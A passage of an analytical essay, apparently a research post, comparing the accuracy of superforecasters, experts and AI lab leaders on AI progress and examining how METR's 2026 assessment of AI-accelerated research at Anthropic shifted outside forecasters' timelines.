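Forecasts were too low again a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic passed superforecasters' $90 billion revenue forecast for the end of 2026 about five months early. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast was $225 billion for all the leading labs by the end of 2026, which Todd thinks may turn out too high.

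### Adoption and wider effects

Superforecasters compare much better with experts when the questions go beyond AI capabilities. The Persuasion Tournament had 38 settled questions by 2025, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. Overall, superforecasters and experts were nearly equally accurate. Since the experts did better on AI, they must have done relatively worse on the other subjects.

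In climate technology, for example, both groups overestimated how cheap hydrogen made with renewable electricity would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Result for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

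In both tables from this tournament, experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters did. That made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Perhaps experts in any technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so. This is a reason for caution about giving AI experts extra weight for their record on AI, since the same tendency might have misled them if progress had slowed.

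The tournament's individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the formula. The formula did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or rare events, so it might do less well on AI.

Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large change in GDP or employment from AI yet. The AI Digest respondents, who were unusually optimistic about AI, overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. An older analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser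 extent, economic measures.

But outsiders have underestimated some kinds of adoption too. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Revenue also partly measures adoption. The case for superforecasters is therefore strongest when an effect depends on how quickly institutions and public opinion change, and weaker when it depends on people choosing to use a better tool.

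Superforecasters have also changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, in 2028. The median expert expected this in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. Someone who adjusts superforecasters' 2026 forecasts because their 2022 forecasts were too slow might therefore overcorrect.

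Superforecasters were also fairly quick to see AI catching up with them. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, describes their predictions about a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with their own. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, earlier than other groups did. Many thought the test's design favoured AI because it relied on superforecasts from 2024. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, though the old human data makes the comparison uncertain.

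These track records are little help in deciding whose views to trust on AI's long-term dangers. In the Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### What lab leaders predicted

Dated predictions make it easier to assess Todd's rule that "six months" means six to 18 months. These are some of the clearest, with what had happened by early December 2026.

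| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2025 | A Millennium problem solved within "a year or year and a half" | OpenAI solved it after 20 months |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's own code in September 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | A world in which "AI is writing essentially all of the code" possible within a year | Not by March 2026 |
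| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Not yet settled |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence that year, or "next year for sure" | Not in 2025, and not so far in 2026 |

The best-known of these is the forecast about code by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, judged that it had not come true on time, though the situation was complicated. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's filing to investors. September 2026 is 18 months after the forecast, so this case is at the edge of Todd's range if Anthropic first passed 90% that month, and further inside it if it did so earlier.

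Amodei didn't make clear whose code he meant. Anthropic's engineers use AI more than most programmers do, so a figure for all the code in the world would be lower. Greenblatt also thinks the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its models probably already wrote most of the company's code, yet staff said that AI made them only 20–40% faster. Even if Amodei was roughly right about the share of code, it doesn't follow that software was being written ten times as fast.

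### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", made in a submission to the White House science office, matters more. The company defined the term as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and expected such systems to work on their own for days or weeks at a time. Greenblatt gave this a 6% chance of happening by early 2027. He proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by July 2027.

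Greenblatt worked backwards from the forecast to the milestones AI would have to reach first. It would need to complete most day-long engineering tasks at a lab by March 2026, most two-week tasks by June and most tasks of several months by September. It would have to automate research engineering almost completely by December. These milestones are useful because outsiders can check them before the final date.

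METR's "time horizon" gives a rough check. It is the length of software task, in human expert time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's figures to estimate performance on a lab's real tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that February was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. Half of that is about six hours, close to the day-long tasks that the March milestone required. METR's 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

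The later milestones looked much harder to meet. In March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. Half of that is 50 hours, a little more than a working week and still short of the two-week tasks that Greenblatt's schedule required by June. Anthropic's forecast was therefore probably too fast, even though its first milestone was nearly on time.

Greenblatt's 6% may still prove a good estimate, but some of his reasoning already looks too cautious. He gave that figure mainly because trends pointed to slower progress. METR's trend implied that AI would reach a three-hour horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview had passed three hours by May. Progress was faster than the trend Greenblatt used, though apparently slower than Anthropic's forecast required.

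A forecast can be much stronger evidence for one side if it succeeds than for the other if it fails. Anthropic never gave a probability, so Greenblatt assumed that it meant about 50%, while his own probability was 6%. If powerful AI arrives by the forecast date, the odds that Anthropic's view is the better guide should rise about eightfold. If it doesn't, an outcome to which Anthropic gave 50% and Greenblatt 94%, those odds should roughly halve. A failed forecast would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement, though most people would remember it as a humiliation.

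### Goals and vague claims

Company goals should be judged separately from forecasts. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had set internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might completely fail to meet them. A goal can be worth announcing even if the speaker gives it a 30% chance, because it helps to direct staff and computing power. These goals therefore shouldn't count as 50% forecasts, and missing them wouldn't show that Altman had bad judgement.

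This goal is also hard to score. "Intern" could mean a system that runs experiments when a researcher asks, or one that can take over a junior employee's whole job. OpenAI could reasonably claim to have met the first standard while outsiders said it had missed the second. The company also decides how much to spend on reaching the goal, so success would partly reflect its determination rather than its forecasting skill.

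Other statements are too vague to score. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as saying that systems which start to point to AGI were "coming into view", and Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. Altman's remark gives no date, and Amodei's would be true even if the chance of AGI in 2026 were 2%.

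Lab leaders also disagree with each other. In August 2025 Hassabis thought something one could reasonably call AGI might arrive in five to ten years, while Anthropic was still predicting powerful AI within about 18 months. Averaging their forecasts hides a difference of several years. Todd's rule covers only near-term claims. Stretching Anthropic's two-year forecast by a factor of one to three would give a range of early 2027 to early 2031, which is too wide to be much use.

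### Selective quotation

Lab leaders' record depends on which statements one counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) selects what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five of its 11 forecasts and found only one correct, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The four misses include Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce that year.

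The score of one in five may be consistent with Todd's view that leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Loud predictions tend to be the boldest, so they are less likely to come true. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd cares mainly about how late it was. Both approaches are defensible, but the misses matter more when deciding whether a capability will arrive by a deadline, and the delay matters more when deciding whether it will arrive at all.

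Selective examples can also make insiders look good. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians, which, quoted alone, would make technology executives seem remarkably perceptive. It also includes one that, quoted alone, would make them seem foolish. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that by the following year AI would probably do any screen-based job better, faster and more cheaply. A fair score would need a list of predictions fixed before the outcomes were known.

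### Many questions, one trend

Even a fair list would contain less evidence than it seems to, because one cause can explain several outcomes. In the Persuasion Tournament, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The unexpectedly fast improvement of language models explains much of all four, so the outcomes weren't independent. If they had been, we could multiply the ratios, and the full set of results would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The real ratio could be closer to 2.5, which is the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities.

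Todd's comparison has the same problem. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizons and revenue all rose partly because the faster trend that began in 2024 continued. Suppose lab leaders gave this a 70% chance and superforecasters gave it 30%. The trend continuing would then multiply the odds favoring the leaders' view over the superforecasters' by about 2.3, however many benchmarks rose as a result. If progress had returned to its old pace, the leaders would have been wrong about nearly everything and the superforecasters would have looked right.

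Forecasts of different kinds of outcomes provide more independent evidence. Revenue depends partly on customers, and public concern depends on politics and the news, so AI could improve quickly without either changing much. The AI Digest respondents were right about capabilities but underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. A group that was simply enthusiastic about AI would have overestimated all three.

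### Private information or a better general view

Lab leaders may have beaten superforecasters because they saw unreleased models, or just because they believed, from public evidence, that AI would keep improving fast. In the second case, an outsider with the same belief should have done about as well.

*AI 2027* is a good test of outside forecasting because its authors had no current access to a lab's models. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI but left in 2024, a year before publication. By Todd's account, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed six months ahead would take about seven to nine months. Something a lab leader placed six months ahead would take six to 18, so the outsiders were at least as accurate as the insiders.

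The comparison somewhat favors the scenario. The 70–90% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and so was grading its own work. The scenario also described the authors' most likely course of events, not their median forecast, which was later. Epoch AI quotes an exchange in which co-author Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031. The authors' medians implied slower progress than the scenario, though still faster than most outsiders expected. In November 2026, the authors moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

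The AI Digest survey suggests that close attention to current results may matter more than a belief in early AGI. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second +0.059, where higher is better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.39). Both groups had chosen to follow AI news and fill in a long survey about it, and most of the second group still expected human-level machines by 2040. The survey therefore can't show how well a real sceptic would have done with the same attention to detail.

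Private information can help insiders forecast better. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. An OpenAI employee who knew the result a few weeks early could have avoided the larger error. But that employee might have been overconfident, since the 25% figure came from OpenAI's own test and Epoch AI later measured at most 18.7%.

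Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, so she had a good record and knew the field well. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March she expected it to pass 100 hours, mainly because of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Anthropic's staff were probably already using the model when she made her January forecast.

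LEAP's panel had similar trouble that spring. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic's staff didn't have METR's figure when the survey opened, but they had been using the model since February, and that experience suggested that 1.5 hours was out of date.

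In each of these cases, the public learned most of what the insiders knew within weeks or a few months. That lead is too short to explain why most researchers expected a Millennium problem to take 30 years, or why LEAP's panellists gave much lower forecasts for FrontierMath than AI Digest's respondents did. All of these people had roughly the same public evidence.

This affects how much of an insider's disagreement with a panel to attribute to inside access. In the example of an insider at 70% and a panel at 10%, the insider's odds are 21 times the panel's. If well-informed outsiders who follow AI closely, such as the best AI Digest respondents, give 50%, their odds are nine times the panel's, and the insider's are only 2.3 times theirs. Most of the disagreement would then come from how people read public evidence. Replacing the panel with better outsiders would achieve most of the improvement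 without anyone having to trust a lab.

A proper test would also need insiders who expected slow progress. If they forecast better than outsiders with the same outlook, access must have helped them. These insiders rarely publish dated forecasts, and reporters have less reason to quote them. LEAP's first surveys found few differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, academics and policy experts, which suggests that working in the industry doesn't by itself make people expect much faster progress. But only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result is weak evidence about people with access to unreleased models.

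No published tournament seems to have scored lab staff as a group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for tournaments on questions six to 24 months ahead to track the accuracy of different types of forecaster, but its examples are machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, not lab staff. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development, but the statement contains no forecast to score.

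Running such a tournament would be difficult even with willing staff. One participant in the Persuasion Tournament later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. This was honourable, and many lab employees would have been bound by secrecy to do the same. But if insiders skip the questions whose answers they already know, their average score will understate the value of inside access.

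## The 2026 assessment of Anthropic that moved outside forecasters

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Within two weeks, several well-known outside forecasters had moved their predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier, although Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

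### How METR measured the pace

Anthropic invited METR to review its data while preparing to sell shares, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models alongside records of training compute, headcount and AI use, which few employees would see together. But they had less direct experience of the models than an ordinary engineer. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

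METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. To put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated them by the day most employees could start using them. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis | How much faster than before |
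|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa says it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which affects how many points a model gains by solving the hardest ones. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on this assumption. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data alone can't rule out an acceleration of only 10%.

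METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including their scores could hide a real change at Anthropic. The company also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make almost any later pace look fast.

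METR's overall judgment covers "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

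In interviews with METR, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the gain came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused the gain.

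In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly developers have judged their own speed in its trials. Even researchers who do work 12 times faster may have to wait for training runs to finish.

### What Anthropic removed

METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a rival could copy a method that speeds up research, but outsiders can't check whether it applies to every redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's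 research.

METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing everything would probably not have ended the disagreement.

METR's judgment of about 2 is close to the 1.9 from the index, so the hidden evidence doesn't seem to have changed the estimate of the overall pace much. It may have made METR more confident that the change was real, since METR's stated range starts at 1.3 rather than 1.1. Readers can't make a similar comparison for the 80%. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was responsible, so outsiders have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgment for that number.

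### The public and private August reports

Anthropic had already disclosed in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report reassuring on the whole, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

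METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to Brinsa, the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR worked through the private figures, one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

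The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. A reader who knew only that the figure was significantly above 1 and below 2 might reasonably have guessed 1.5. The omission mattered because crossing the threshold has consequences under Anthropic's own policy, and because forecasters were trying to estimate this number.

The public report came out on 14 August and METR's assessment on 5 November, 83 days later. Someone who had read the private version in August would have had a lead of about 2.7 months, close to Shlegeris's estimate of the lead that a lab job gives. They would also have learned early about the rate of progress, which is the kind of information that stays useful longest.

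### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project made the largest change. On 16 August its forecasters had reported that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives their median dates for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

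On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a harder milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down much. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They said METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

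They calculated that METR's figures implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Other plausible inputs give very different answers.

| Total pace compared with before | Pace due to AI, if AI causes half the increase | Pace due to AI, if AI causes 80% of the increase |
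|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.20 times | 1.32 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2.00 times | 2.60 times |

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If he meant the part due to AI, METR's central figures are inconsistent with his forecast, but the lower end of its range is not.

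The AI Futures Project's own model had also implied a smaller speedup. Even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. To make new forecasts, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. With 1.7 as the current speedup, the model's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027.

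Selecting futures in this way doesn't show how likely METR's estimate is to be right. A probability of 4% is odds of 1 to 24. If METR's report was ten times as likely with an acceleration of at least 1.7 as with a smaller one, the 4% should rise only to 29%. Reaching 80% would take a factor of 96, which is hard to justify when METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3. However, the forecasters could reasonably conclude that their model had been too confident, and they looked for errors in it. Starting from 20% instead of 4%, the same factor of ten gives 71%, so how far to move depends a lot on how much one trusted the old model.

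### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra argued that if AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be making researchers several times faster. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. Suppose each normally contributes half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

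Software research needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter about equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling progress then takes nine times as much labour, and multiplying it by 2.5 takes about six times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed today is about 10 times, which she finds surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff reported.

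The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the required speed-up depends heavily on the starting figure. If AI makes total progress only 1.3 times as fast, researchers would need to be 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast by the same calculation, even before allowing for harder ideas.

Running the calculation backwards shows what earlier evidence about researchers' speed implied. For example, METR researcher Kwa used Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa 2026). Some colleagues at METR disagreed. The table leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, and including it would lower the figures in the last column.

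| Evidence | Speed-up of researchers | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimate by Greenblatt, cited in August | 1.7 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |
| Kwa's minimum, July | 2 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic staff survey, April | 4 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| Anthropic staff polls, October | 12 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

The first row fits Greenblatt's expectation of 1.15 to 1.3 well. The table also suggests why outsiders were surprised. Those who heavily discounted the staff's answers, as past research on self-reports recommends, arrived at a pace well below METR's estimate. Taking the October polls at face value would have given a closer figure, though a somewhat high one.

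This doesn't prove that the discount was wrong in spring. Lifland and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. If that was correct, the April survey's results were too high, and the forecasters' mistake was to expect AI's effect to grow more slowly than it did. The survey was also mainly about coding, which is only part of research.

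Some outsiders had asked for better evidence before they would change their forecasts. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence on acceleration "extremely limited" and asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let someone else review it privately. The rest of the title says the writer would "radically shorten" their timelines if the claim were true. METR's assessment is roughly the review the essay requested.

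### Whether forecasters should have moved earlier

Mowshowitz changed his views only a little in response to METR's report, and thought that anyone who changed theirs a lot was correcting an old mistake. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asks these forecasters, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?"

Suppose a forecaster would give a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 50% chance if METR found that progress had doubled, and 5% if it didn't. If they think METR is 60% likely to find a doubling, their forecast should already be 32% before the report appears. If their forecast is 10%, they must think that finding is only about 11% likely. A large update is therefore reasonable only for forecasters who had good reason to think the finding unlikely.

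Anthropic had published several hints that it wasn't. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier system card had put the acceleration on the company's index at about 1.7, so METR's 1.9 was only slightly higher. About six weeks before the assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. An outsider who took these documents seriously should have changed their forecast in September.

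But there were reasons to expect a smaller number. Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet doubling its research speed, although it was about to sell shares to investors who would welcome fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, even though it had followed the subject closely for years. If such well-informed people were surprised, it was not obviously foolish to forecast an 11% chance.

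Mowshowitz's criticism therefore applies better to the pace of progress than to its cause. The public had a fairly good estimate of the pace, but no independent judgment that AI caused most of the change. That judgment matters more for long-range forecasts, because an acceleration caused by AI could continue as AI improves, while a burst of hiring or one successful training run might not be repeatable.

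### Reasons to doubt the acceleration or its continuation

Some doubts predated METR's report. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for the jump in scores with Mythos Preview. The jump was a single data point, and Anthropic had been behind on the index and may just have caught up. The company might also have used an unusually large amount of compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Or models might have learned general skills that helped on many agentic tasks, in which an AI carries out a series of steps by itself. Todd thought these explanations were more likely than AI making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

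METR's work weakens some of these explanations more than others. Newer unreleased models also scored well, which makes a single lucky jump less likely, and METR confidently rejected faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It remains possible that Anthropic was catching up after its slow period before late 2025. It is also hard to rule out that models learned general skills, which would raise benchmark scores whether or not researchers were working faster. By November Todd seems to have become more bullish. A post quoted by Mowshowitz extrapolates Anthropic's data on automation to "plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027".

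The shift to reasoning models could also explain part of the change. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four public measures, apparently because of reasoning models such as o1, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so some of the slower early progress may have come from older kinds of models. This can't explain all of the change, because reasoning models were already common for much of the period before October 2025.

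The estimated size of the acceleration also depends on when it is assumed to have started. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's index written after the release of Mythos Preview, found that growth had become 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, a few months later. The estimate is this sensitive because there are so few models after the change.

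A forecaster can also accept METR's estimates but doubt what others concluded from them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called the report a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. But Davidson updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence. For this to happen, better models have to produce more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research even without extra compute, and that research has to produce better models.

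The report was most informative about the first step, since labour at Anthropic seemed to have grown faster than Davidson expected for each gain on the index. It was less informative about compute. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But compute could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to show whether it will. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

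Davidson thought the evidence for accelerating progress was not overwhelming and "could still go either way". Mowshowitz had criticised others for revising their forecasts too late, but he also thought some were now overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, reasoning that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when something happens.

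### What METR's word adds to an employee's

An employee who said that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace would have shares in the company and might know only one team's work. METR's staff took no payment and looked at data from across the company. They had access to the metrics themselves, so they could notice when employees' impressions differed from the data. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations, although AI companies give it free tokens for its research.

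METR's past behaviour also makes it more credible. In May METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in November it criticised the wording of the new one. Its team had not expected much acceleration, so it is unlikely to have found it just because it was looking for it. In the earlier example of a report that multiplies the odds by 21, reducing the chance of an automatic report from 30% to 5% raised the listener's probability from 23% to 52%. METR's advantage over an executive could be about that large.

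METR's assessment could be wrong even though METR is independent. Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse individual requests, so misleading records would have misled METR too. Employees' beliefs about AI's share of the speed-up may also have influenced METR's 80%, even though METR knew that people overestimate such things. METR has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic if it wants further access, but it also works on AI risk, which gives it some reason to publish alarming findings. Outsiders can't tell how strong these opposing pressures are.

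Outsiders can check a little more when the models are public, because they can test the same models and compare results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented results from METR's tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. But these tests measure what AI can do, and METR's most important claim was about how much AI had changed the pace of work inside a company.

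### Several forecasters with one source

By mid-November, Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Davidson had all moved in the same direction, but they were responding to the same report, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than three independent changes would have been. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. In August, Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when estimating how fast AI's effect on coding was growing. The AI Futures Project used a simple model of Davidson's as one of its methods.

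Its other methods also relied on closely related data.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 | METR's estimate of the pace |
| Extend the growth in AI's reported help to staff | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extend the growth in automated research tasks | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own data |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the index | July or December 2027 | METR's estimate, partly combined with self-reports |
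| Keep simulated futures that match METR | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

The dates are fairly close together, but an error in Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation could make most of them too early. Their agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular way of extending the trend.

Suppose five forecasters each start at 10% for some capability, read METR's report, and decide that such a report is ten times as likely if the capability is coming as if it isn't. Each should move to 53%, and their combined forecast should also be 53%, because they all read the same report. Someone who treated the five forecasts as independent evidence would raise the odds by a factor of 100,000 and get 99.99%.

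The five may each have a little evidence of their own, such as experience with public models. If each person's own evidence raises the odds by a further 20%, the combined forecast should be 73%. By reading the report separately, they can also catch mistakes in arithmetic or logic, but they can't correct a mistake in the redacted data. So a similar assessment of OpenAI by a different team would add more than the forecasts of another 50 people who had read METR's.

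## Ways to make private information checkable

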